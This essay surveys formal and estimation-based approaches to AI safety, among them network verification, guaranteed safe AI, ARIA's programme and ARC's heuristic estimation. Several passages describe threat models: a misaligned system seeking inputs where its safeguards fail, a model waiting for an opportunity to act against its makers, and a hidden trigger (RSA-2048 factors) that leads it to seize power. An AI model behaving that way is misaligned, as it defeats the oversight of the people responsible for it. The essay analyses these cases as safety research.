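In his sketch of that proof, Yao argues that because a small change to the weights generally changes a network's margin of safety, a small change can always make a safe network unsafe. This is true only of networks already at the edge of the safe range. Suppose a network computes $w\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and any output above 1 is harmful. Every $w$ from 0 to 1 is safe, so changing $w$ from 0.5 to 0.51 does no harm. Yao also drew 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372 per cent) met a safety threshold of 1 per cent. He presents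 this as support for the theorem, but the sample would have contained no safe policies if they formed a set of measure zero.

Another argument is that training will not find safe behaviour, on the assumption that only one of all conceivable behaviours is safe. Like the argument from counting goals, this wrongly treats training as a random pick. Yao's more philosophical argument would rule out ordinary image classifiers as well as safe AI. He says that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, and that teaching safety would require examples that only a complete list could supply. But people can label photographs of cats without being able to write down the rule for recognising them.

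Yao's defence of worst-case analysis is more convincing. A capable system with the wrong goal would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average behaviour would offer little reassurance. This is a good reason to care about the worst input to a given network. But the hardness theorem is about the worst network, and Yao's argument extends to that only if somebody has deliberately built a network that is hard to check. Cryptography makes this possible, for example by hiding a trigger that nobody can find without a secret key.

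A month later Yao argued in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) that every useful network must fail catastrophically. Large enough networks can imitate any continuous function, and Yao claims that nearly all functions are full of abrupt changes. But a family of networks that can represent dangerous functions also includes harmless ones, such as a network that always outputs zero. The paper also treats any change in a ReLU network's slope as a catastrophe. By that standard the absolute value of $x$ has a catastrophe at zero, though the change in slope there is harmless. Neither paper gives a sound reason to think safe AI is impossible.

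### What people can verify now

The verification competition has taken place every year since 2020. It grew from 8 teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 11 in 2026. The 2026 edition set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, each with a time limit. These four groups of networks show the range:

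| Task | Weights | Numbers in each input |
|---|---|---|
| Warning aircraft of collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

Tools did not necessarily solve all of these proposed problems, and only 18 of them involved the largest network. Today's language models are transformers, but they have hundreds of billions of weights.

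A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so they discover a mistaken "proof" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Programming errors are a real risk in such complicated software. The second-placed team wrote its tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, argues that a proof that ignores rounding is irrelevant to the real system. That is too sweeping, since PyRAT, one of the competing tools, can allow for rounding. But the concern is legitimate, and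 the competition's organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because a tool could previously get credit for a counterexample that only just fell outside the specification.

The specifications themselves are a more serious limit. A typical one requires that small changes to one photograph leave the classification unchanged. A classifier that identifies cats by the sofas they sit on could meet this requirement, because replacing the sofa with a lawn is not a small change. Proving that the classifier recognises cats in general would require defining the set of all cat photographs in terms of pixel brightness values, which nobody can do.

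### Shorter proofs through understanding

General-purpose verifiers can be used without understanding how a network works. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether that understanding makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list of four, each between 0 and 63, and tried to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. Checking a model on every possible list is a valid proof, but there are $64^4$ lists, about 16.8 million.

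The researchers examined the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that receives the most attention. A proof can therefore consider the last number (where the network computes its answer), the largest number and its closest rival, and assume the worst case for the rest, instead of considering whole lists. That leaves at most $64^3$ combinations, about 262,000.

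The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing proofs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more accurate account of its mechanism gave a stronger guarantee. But shortening the proofs also weakened the guarantees, mainly because it is hard to prove that the unexplained remainder of the weights contains no structure that matters. This happened even in networks that only pick the largest of four numbers, which is discouraging for language models.

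In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark describes a different use of understanding a network, which is to replace it with a program. His group took a network that had learned to add, automatically extracted its algorithm as a short computer program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. This is a good option when a short program exists. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and recognising a cat is probably one of those tasks.

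### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding three components to an AI system to try to avoid having to understand the network. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets this specification, or at least a sound limit on the probability of harm, and people can check the result.

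For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision. The verifier would have to show that, according to the world model, each manoeuvre the driving system proposed stayed within that limit. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with events on the road and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverged, because switching off a car in traffic is also unsafe.

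The network that proposes the manoeuvre can be opaque, because the proof is about its output and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well. If other domains also have rules much simpler than the systems that act in them, a proof about an action's consequences may be feasible even though a proof about the network is not. This is probably the best answer the theory-first approach has to the difficulty of describing deep learning precisely in mathematics.

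Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A car that drives a million miles without failure also offers limited reassurance, because one that fails on average once in a million miles has a 37 per cent chance of doing the same. Other drivers may also behave differently around automated cars over time, and the old results would then no longer apply. For comparison, they note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later cut failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

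"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks each component of its framework by how much assurance that component would give. The weakest world models are only implicit in the training data, while stronger ones can be inspected by experts or follow provably from the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, from no assurance through improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. Only the top three levels count as strong guarantees.

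### Can anyone specify the world, or harm?

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal errors. The proof did not guarantee a landing, or even that the computer's transistors would work. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

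Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus would do might require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and in 2024 a map of about a millionth of one human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

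A commenter on the essay replied that Dickson had attacked the wrong proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is a fair defence of the narrower proposal, since engineers can prove that a machine correctly checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences. That proof would not show that a sequence missing from the list is harmless, which the more ambitious example requires.

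Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A plan that is safe according to the model is then safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the error rate $\epsilon$ is one in a million per step, a 1,000-step plan is safe with at least 99.9 per cent probability. At one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to 37 per cent. The formula is sound, but people cannot prove the value of $\epsilon$. They must estimate it by comparing the model with the world, and new situations can make the estimate wrong. Hatfield-Dodds makes this point when he says that a world model moves the problem without solving it.

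Their second reply is that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only in that AI's weights, where nobody could inspect it. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the system might propose, while an attacker needs only one that works.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it may be the strongest practical argument for the proposal, because regulators and outside experts could then challenge each assumption. But since the guarantee depends on those assumptions, it is better described as conditional, which is weaker than the name "guaranteed safe" suggests.

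Harm is as hard to specify as the world. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice does harm depends on who follows it. A rule against advice that the system "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system may find harmful actions that still score well on it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept all this, but answer that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that specifying the whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness.

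*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience, along with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Earlier research has shown how to measure the error between the two in some settings. This approach would help with the difficulty of modelling something as large as the world, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm.

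### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research for the government, put this idea into practice through a £59 million programme that began in 2024. The programme followed *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which suggested that combining scientific world models with proofs might make powerful AI safe. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs.

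ARIA has since dropped that aim. In late 2025 it cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit for specialised machine learning, and moved the money to general tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA adds on its *Safeguarded AI* page that events had disproved the assumption that developers might not release dangerous AI openly.

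The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents write both software and proofs that the software is correct. One of its methods uses certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance from its target at every step. The square of the distance then falls by three-quarters each time, which proves that the machine will settle at the target. For complicated systems, an AI can search for a quantity that shrinks in this way, and a small trusted program can check the result.

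ARIA's stated reasons do not include deep learning's resistance to mathematics, but the programme has moved towards problems where people can write the specification, since a secure login is much easier to define than a harmless conversation. Verified software would make it harder for an AI to break into a power station, but it would not show what the AI is trying to do. Hatfield-Dodds supports such work but says it is no substitute for making general AI systems safe.

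In August 2026 ARIA moved the area into a broader one called *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, without changing its remit or cutting any active funding. The main programme ends in 2027 and includes eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page also lists 15 smaller projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. These are closer to the older theoretical work and include Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and a project on singular learning theory.

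### Cryptography as a model

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, is a new non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that aims to build foundations for AI safety like those of modern cryptography. Its founders are Adam Tauman Kalai, who worked on the hallucination theorems and left OpenAI to start the institute, and the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

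For most of history, people invented codes, others broke them, and the inventors patched them. In the 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a precise definition of secrecy. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length and receives an encrypted copy of one of them. The code is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can correctly guess which message was encrypted noticeably more than half the time. Cryptographers then prove that anyone who could break a particular code could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard.

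Such a proof covers every attacker within the stated limits, including ones nobody has imagined, and doesn't require knowing how the attacker thinks. This is attractive when the attacker may be an AI more capable than its makers. RESI hopes to find definitions of this kind for AI safety, build mechanisms that satisfy them, and prove which goals are impossible. It also hopes to learn whether guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions into larger systems.

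The comparison with cryptography is strongest for mechanisms around a model. One possible topic for RESI is how to delegate a task to an untrusted system and verify the result, which cryptographers have studied for decades. The comparison is weaker for the model itself, because cryptographers design codes that they can prove secure, whereas gradient descent produces weights that nobody designed to make proofs possible. Secrecy can also be defined using only messages, keys and computing power, and nobody has found an equally simple definition of harm.

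RESI says this approach has to be fast enough. It expects AI tools to speed up its research and says that definitions and impossibility results can be useful before a complete solution exists. It has not yet chosen the leaders or topics of its working groups.

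## Estimating behaviour from the weights without proof

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley. Like people who verify networks formally, ARC's researchers want to use a network's weights to work out what it will do, but they have given up on proving the answer.

### Why ARC gave up on proof

ARC supported work by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues that proved bounds on the accuracy of small networks that pick the largest of four numbers. ARC concluded from this work that provable guarantees would be unworkable for large networks. According to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the task. Each interaction leaves an error term, and the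 proof has to assume the worst about all of them at once. For example, 10,000 error terms, each of size 0.01 and unknown sign, could add up to 100 at worst. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 1.

A proof that used the smaller figure would have to show that no hidden pattern lines up the signs, and it is notoriously hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than the others, but a proof has long seemed out of reach.

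ARC's remedy is to assume no structure until somebody points some out. Suppose an alarm sounds only if switches 1 and 2 are both on and switches 2 and 3 are both on, and each switch is on half the time. Treating the two conditions as independent gives an estimate that the alarm sounds 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. Someone then points out that switch 2 appears in both conditions, and the estimate rises to 1/8, which is correct. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof's conclusion, its conclusion is always open to revision.

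For the networks that pick the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits did. But a heuristic estimate can be wrong, and you can't tell from the calculation when it is.

ARC also scores explanations, using a method it calls surprise accounting. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, this result carries 256 bits of surprise, the same as 256 coin tosses all landing heads. One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and leaves about 106 bits of surprise. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves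 no surprise.

### Counting prime factors

A mechanistic estimate is a prediction that someone deduces from a system's inner workings (for a network, its weights), without assuming that unseen outputs resemble the sampled ones. ARC illustrates the difference with a problem from number theory. What share of the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors? Repeated factors count, so 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let $\lambda(i)$ be +1 if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let

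$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i)$$

The share of even cases is then $(1+S)/2$.

Suppose someone works out $\lambda$ for 1,000 of these numbers, chosen at random, and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, so the values add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the other billion numbers resemble these 1,000, so it divides 40 by 1,000, which gives $S = 0.04$ and a share of 52 per cent. The mechanistic estimate divides the same 40 by $2^{30}$, which gives a share of about 50.000002 per cent.

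The mechanistic estimate has the larger divisor because it is based on the assumption that $\lambda$ is +1 half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another. The best guess for every unexamined number is therefore 0, whatever the examined values are. The thousand known values add 40 to the sum, the rest add nothing, and the average is over all $2^{30}$ numbers. After $m$ evaluations, sampling divides the sum by $m$, while the mechanistic estimate still divides it by $2^{30}$.

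If the presumption is right, the true $S$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or 0.00003, and the mechanistic estimate is wrong by about that much. The sampling estimate is typically wrong by $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03, a thousand times more. But if 60 per cent of the numbers had an even number of factors, sampling would soon reveal it, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near 50 per cent until someone had examined a large part of the billion numbers. ARC accepts this, but claims that any such failure has a reason, which somebody could supply to the estimator as advice.

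Mathematicians had already proved that the cases split evenly in the long run. ARC had no proof of the independence assumption, but noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis implies only that the values cancel about as well as independent coin tosses would, which is enough for this estimate.

### One layer at a time

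To apply the idea to a network, ARC starts with a description of the inputs and calculates what each layer does to it. Take a ReLU unit whose total $z$ follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Negative totals become zero, so its average output is

$$E[\text{ReLU}(z)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40$$

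Calculating this number doesn't require running any inputs through the unit. The average of the squared output is 0.5, so the variance is about 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34.

Suppose a unit in the next layer takes twice the output of one such unit and subtracts the output of another, and the two are independent. Its total has a mean of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and a variance of (4 + 1) × 0.34 = 1.70. If we treat this total as normally distributed too, a similar integral gives the unit an average output of 0.74. The exact average is 0.65. The approximation is poor because the total combines only two outputs, too few to make its distribution close to normal. A combination of several hundred outputs is usually close to normal, so the method suits wide networks.

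Tracking more statistics reduces the remaining error. ARC uses statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* introduced the method, which is called cumulant propagation. Each extra order requires much more computation. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 16.8 million third-order ones, although many of them are duplicates.

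### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates never have to be worse than sampling. In its average-case form, the matching sampling principle holds that every architecture $M$ has a mechanistic estimator $G$ that takes the weights $\theta$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, needs about as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and satisfies

$$E_\theta\left[\big(G(\theta,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, E_\theta\left[\text{Var}_x\, M_\theta(x)\right]$$

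The left side is the squared error of the estimate, averaged over networks with random weights. The right side is the average squared error from running each network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and averaging the outputs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 runs per network.

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling itself would satisfy it. ARC has no formal definition of the word, so the principle is not yet a complete mathematical statement, and its researchers judge case by case what counts as mechanistic. For instance, they allow an estimator to examine randomly chosen parts of a system, but not to infer that the unexamined parts are similar.

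ARC's *Competing with sampling* states a stronger version that covers every setting of the weights, including those that training produces. In this version, the estimator also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to a person. An explanation could simply contain the right answer, so ARC requires the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network. In the version that matters most for safety, a second program tracks the training process and builds the explanation in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

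### Results for random networks

The best result so far concerns networks like the cat-and-dog classifier but with more layers and with random weights. For a fixed number of layers of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) proves that a form of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$ if the network is wide enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This method takes the weights of one particular network and averages over its inputs. That is much closer to what a safety test requires than theories of infinitely wide networks, which usually fix an input and average over random weights.

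The proof assumes units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ordinary ReLU units. At a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, they became worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These figures count arithmetic operations, but most of the existing code's running time goes to operations that hardly affect the count.

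The theory was useful in designing the method. It predicted that tracking $K$ orders of cumulants would make the squared error shrink as $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the network's width. With three orders, doubling the width would cut the squared error to an eighth. Errors in wide networks followed this rule closely. The theory also required two corrections to the simplest algorithm, and when Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped shrinking with width.

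### A contest on deeper networks

Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get very deep. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better methods. Entrants could use any technique, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

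The warm-up round used networks 256 units wide with eight hidden layers. The leading entries seemed to combine ARC's third-order method with small trained networks that adjusted its estimates. The next round, Phase 1, increased the depth to 32 layers and allowed enough computation to run each network about 65,000 times. Its best methods were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

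*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the entries, gives some idea of the gap, though its author wrote it with AI assistance and it deserves some caution. The most interesting mechanistic entry in the survey cut the squared error of ARC's third-order method by 77 per cent at layer 32, but its error was still 7.94 times that of a refined form of sampling. The same team also used a mechanistic calculation of the first nine layers to correct a sampled estimate, which reduced the error by about 18 per cent.

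For Phase 2, which closed in October 2026, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's methods had easily beaten sampling.

The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good estimator exists, so a contest that lasted a few months cannot refute it. But Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's confidence that such estimators are within reach, because random networks were supposed to be the easy case.

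### Estimating rare outputs

ARC wants these methods mainly for behaviour too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, 10,000 test runs will almost certainly miss it. Knowing the model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find a single case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

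In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, working with ARC, tested two ways to estimate how often a small language model's top prediction would be a particular unlikely token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use the equivalent of 65,536 model runs, and the researchers checked the estimates against about four billion runs. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having searched. The other, which is closer to ARC's ideas, fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to tokens and extrapolates into the tail. Both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better.

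After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks with random weights, as Hilton explains in his talk *Low probability estimation*. The results were stronger. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. Their mechanistic estimate had a relative error under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, or about two in a million, and it was more accurate than every rival method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

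This is impressive, but rare events in a random network happen by chance. Safety researchers worry about rare events that training has made possible, such as a model acting against its makers after waiting for an opportunity. Those events depend on the kind of structure that random networks lack.

### The route to safety and its gaps

ARC hopes eventually to monitor a powerful model throughout its training and record the structure that training adds to the weights. An estimator would use this record and a description of the inputs to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe. A slower but trusted AI system could define what counts as a catastrophe by examining the model's outputs at length. Engineers would then train the model to lower the estimate. This method would not require the model to misbehave in testing.

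Most of the plan is still missing. ARC says it does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which training has added structure, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if it kept failing to find one it understood. In 2025 it made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final weights are trained. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work even there, because training can make the high-order statistics it drops the most important ones. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the small network's weights soon stopped being random.

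It is also unclear what form an explanation should take. ARC's best guess is that explaining structure means compressing it. A very short program can completely describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, because the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. But the only way to use that program is to repeat the training. ARC suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

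Deliberately obscured weights are a more fundamental obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights like this, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch the training and note each piece of structure as it forms. This is sensible for a company that trains its own models, but it doesn't help someone who receives a finished model from a stranger.

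Real data present another problem, because deduction cannot reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, as long as the analysis of the model stays deductive. For example, if the inputs come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, ARC could estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output. ARC justifies this by arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the natural world to do so. This argument is weaker when the inputs come from people who want the model to fail.

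Finally, someone has to specify what counts as good behaviour. ARC has spent very little time on this, and Mike Winer, who wrote its 2026 overview, considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. He favours systems that help users according to their present preferences and leave hard questions for the users to judge later. Training would then have to reward actions that improve the world rather than actions that only persuade the user it has improved.

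### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's answers

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its plans, and published his reasons with ARC's support. His greatest worry was that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to include this as an unexplained fact. But if "the model behaves well when asked" can also be included as an unexplained fact, the explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

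He also feared that a search that rewarded deeper explanations could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's laws and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception. The model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having a theory connecting them.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chances against a particular opponent. ARC would assume only facts about outside data without explaining them, and it prefers simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "this model behaves well" isn't simple, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano also expects a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, to replace the earlier plan of dividing effort among many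 questions. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, and the estimator would run for longer to handle them.

This line is much clearer than the old one. It also makes the programme more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges, and ARC has not yet tested it on a trained network of any complexity.

*Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) raises objections about estimating rare events. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 1 in 5,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in 8 in a trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the figure is 1 in 5,000. The weights may contain no information about which figure is closer, because the correlation depends on what people write. ARC's answer at the time was that an estimate only needs to be as good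 as what the model "knows", but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what that meant.

Christiano's newer answer is that ARC should learn whatever facts about the data are needed to predict the model's loss, since these should include everything the model could have learned about its surroundings. This makes the idea more specific, but Matolcsi's practical objection still stands, because a model may have learned nothing about how often real prompts will trigger its rare failures.

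Matolcsi's hardest case, which Christiano devised, is a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and then tries to seize power. Any ordinary distribution of test inputs gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so training against the estimate would barely affect that behaviour. ARC wants its methods to handle distributions that people can describe but cannot sample from, such as "the correct factors of this number". Matolcsi knew of no worked-out way to do this, and a person or an automatic search would also have to come up with the right description.

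### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He sees its programme as a backup in case existing safety methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of that at 20 to 30 per cent.

One of the two bets behind the programme is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. Mathematicians have almost always eventually understood the phenomena that surprised them, such as the behaviour of simulated billiard balls or patterns in the primes. On this view, a trained network is more complicated than what they usually study, but not different in kind.

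The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Gradient descent finds a network's abilities, so a similar search running alongside it might find the explanations. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely. He is somewhat encouraged by mathematics, where people have discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. But mathematicians mostly notice patterns simple enough for a person to state. Such patterns may also be easier to explain, and many of the patterns in a trained network are probably not that simple.

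He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically, doing so for models trained on real data, and answering questions that sampling cannot. Including smaller benefits, he thinks the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. Matolcsi recalled that people at ARC had usually given their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance, so recent progress does not seem to have made them more confident, although the goals have become harder.

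Christiano adds that if ARC fails, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That is plausible because ARC can compare the error of its estimates with that of sampling using the same amount of compute, a kind of check that MIRI lacked.

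## What "pre-paradigmatic" means and how research becomes concrete

ARC's researchers can check their progress because they agree on how to measure an estimate's error and what it has to beat. Much of AI safety has no such agreed test, which is a large part of what Hendrycks and Woodside meant in 2022 when they called many approaches pre-paradigmatic.

The word "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he describes a paradigm as a concrete achievement that other scientists take as a model for their work. It has to be impressive enough to win people over from rival approaches and leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* did this for the study of light, which until then had only competing schools, each with its own favourite observations.

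### Electricity before Franklin

Kuhn's best-known example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories of it as important experimenters. One group regarded attraction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another gave attraction and repulsion equal status. Both had trouble explaining conduction. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that could run through some materials, which explained conduction but left many cases of attraction and repulsion unexplained.

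With no common ground, each author rebuilt the subject from its foundations, chose experiments that suited their own account, and wrote as much to argue with other schools as to explain nature. They also overlooked important facts. For example, chaff jumps towards a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off, but hardly any early writers mentioned the bounce, because it looked mechanical rather than electrical.

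Some researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin explained the jar by proposing that one side of the glass gains as much fluid as the other side loses. Kuhn thinks this explanation was the most effective argument for Franklin's theory, which became the paradigm even though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Researchers could then stop debating fundamentals and build special equipment to study narrower questions.

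### How well the description fits AI safety

CeSIA's *AI Safety is Challenging*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, calls AI safety "still pre-paradigmatic" because researchers disagree about the core problems and the main threats. Some worry most about a takeover by AI systems and others about a gradual loss of control, and each side's research can look almost useless to the other. In complexity theory, by contrast, a trained reader who sees a new lower bound on the time needed to solve a problem knows roughly what it adds, whoever proved it.

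Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, describes its field similarly in *Pre-paradigmatic*. Researchers in the field broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining, but they have no agreed concepts or methods. Dovetail therefore presents many of its research problems as searches for definitions.

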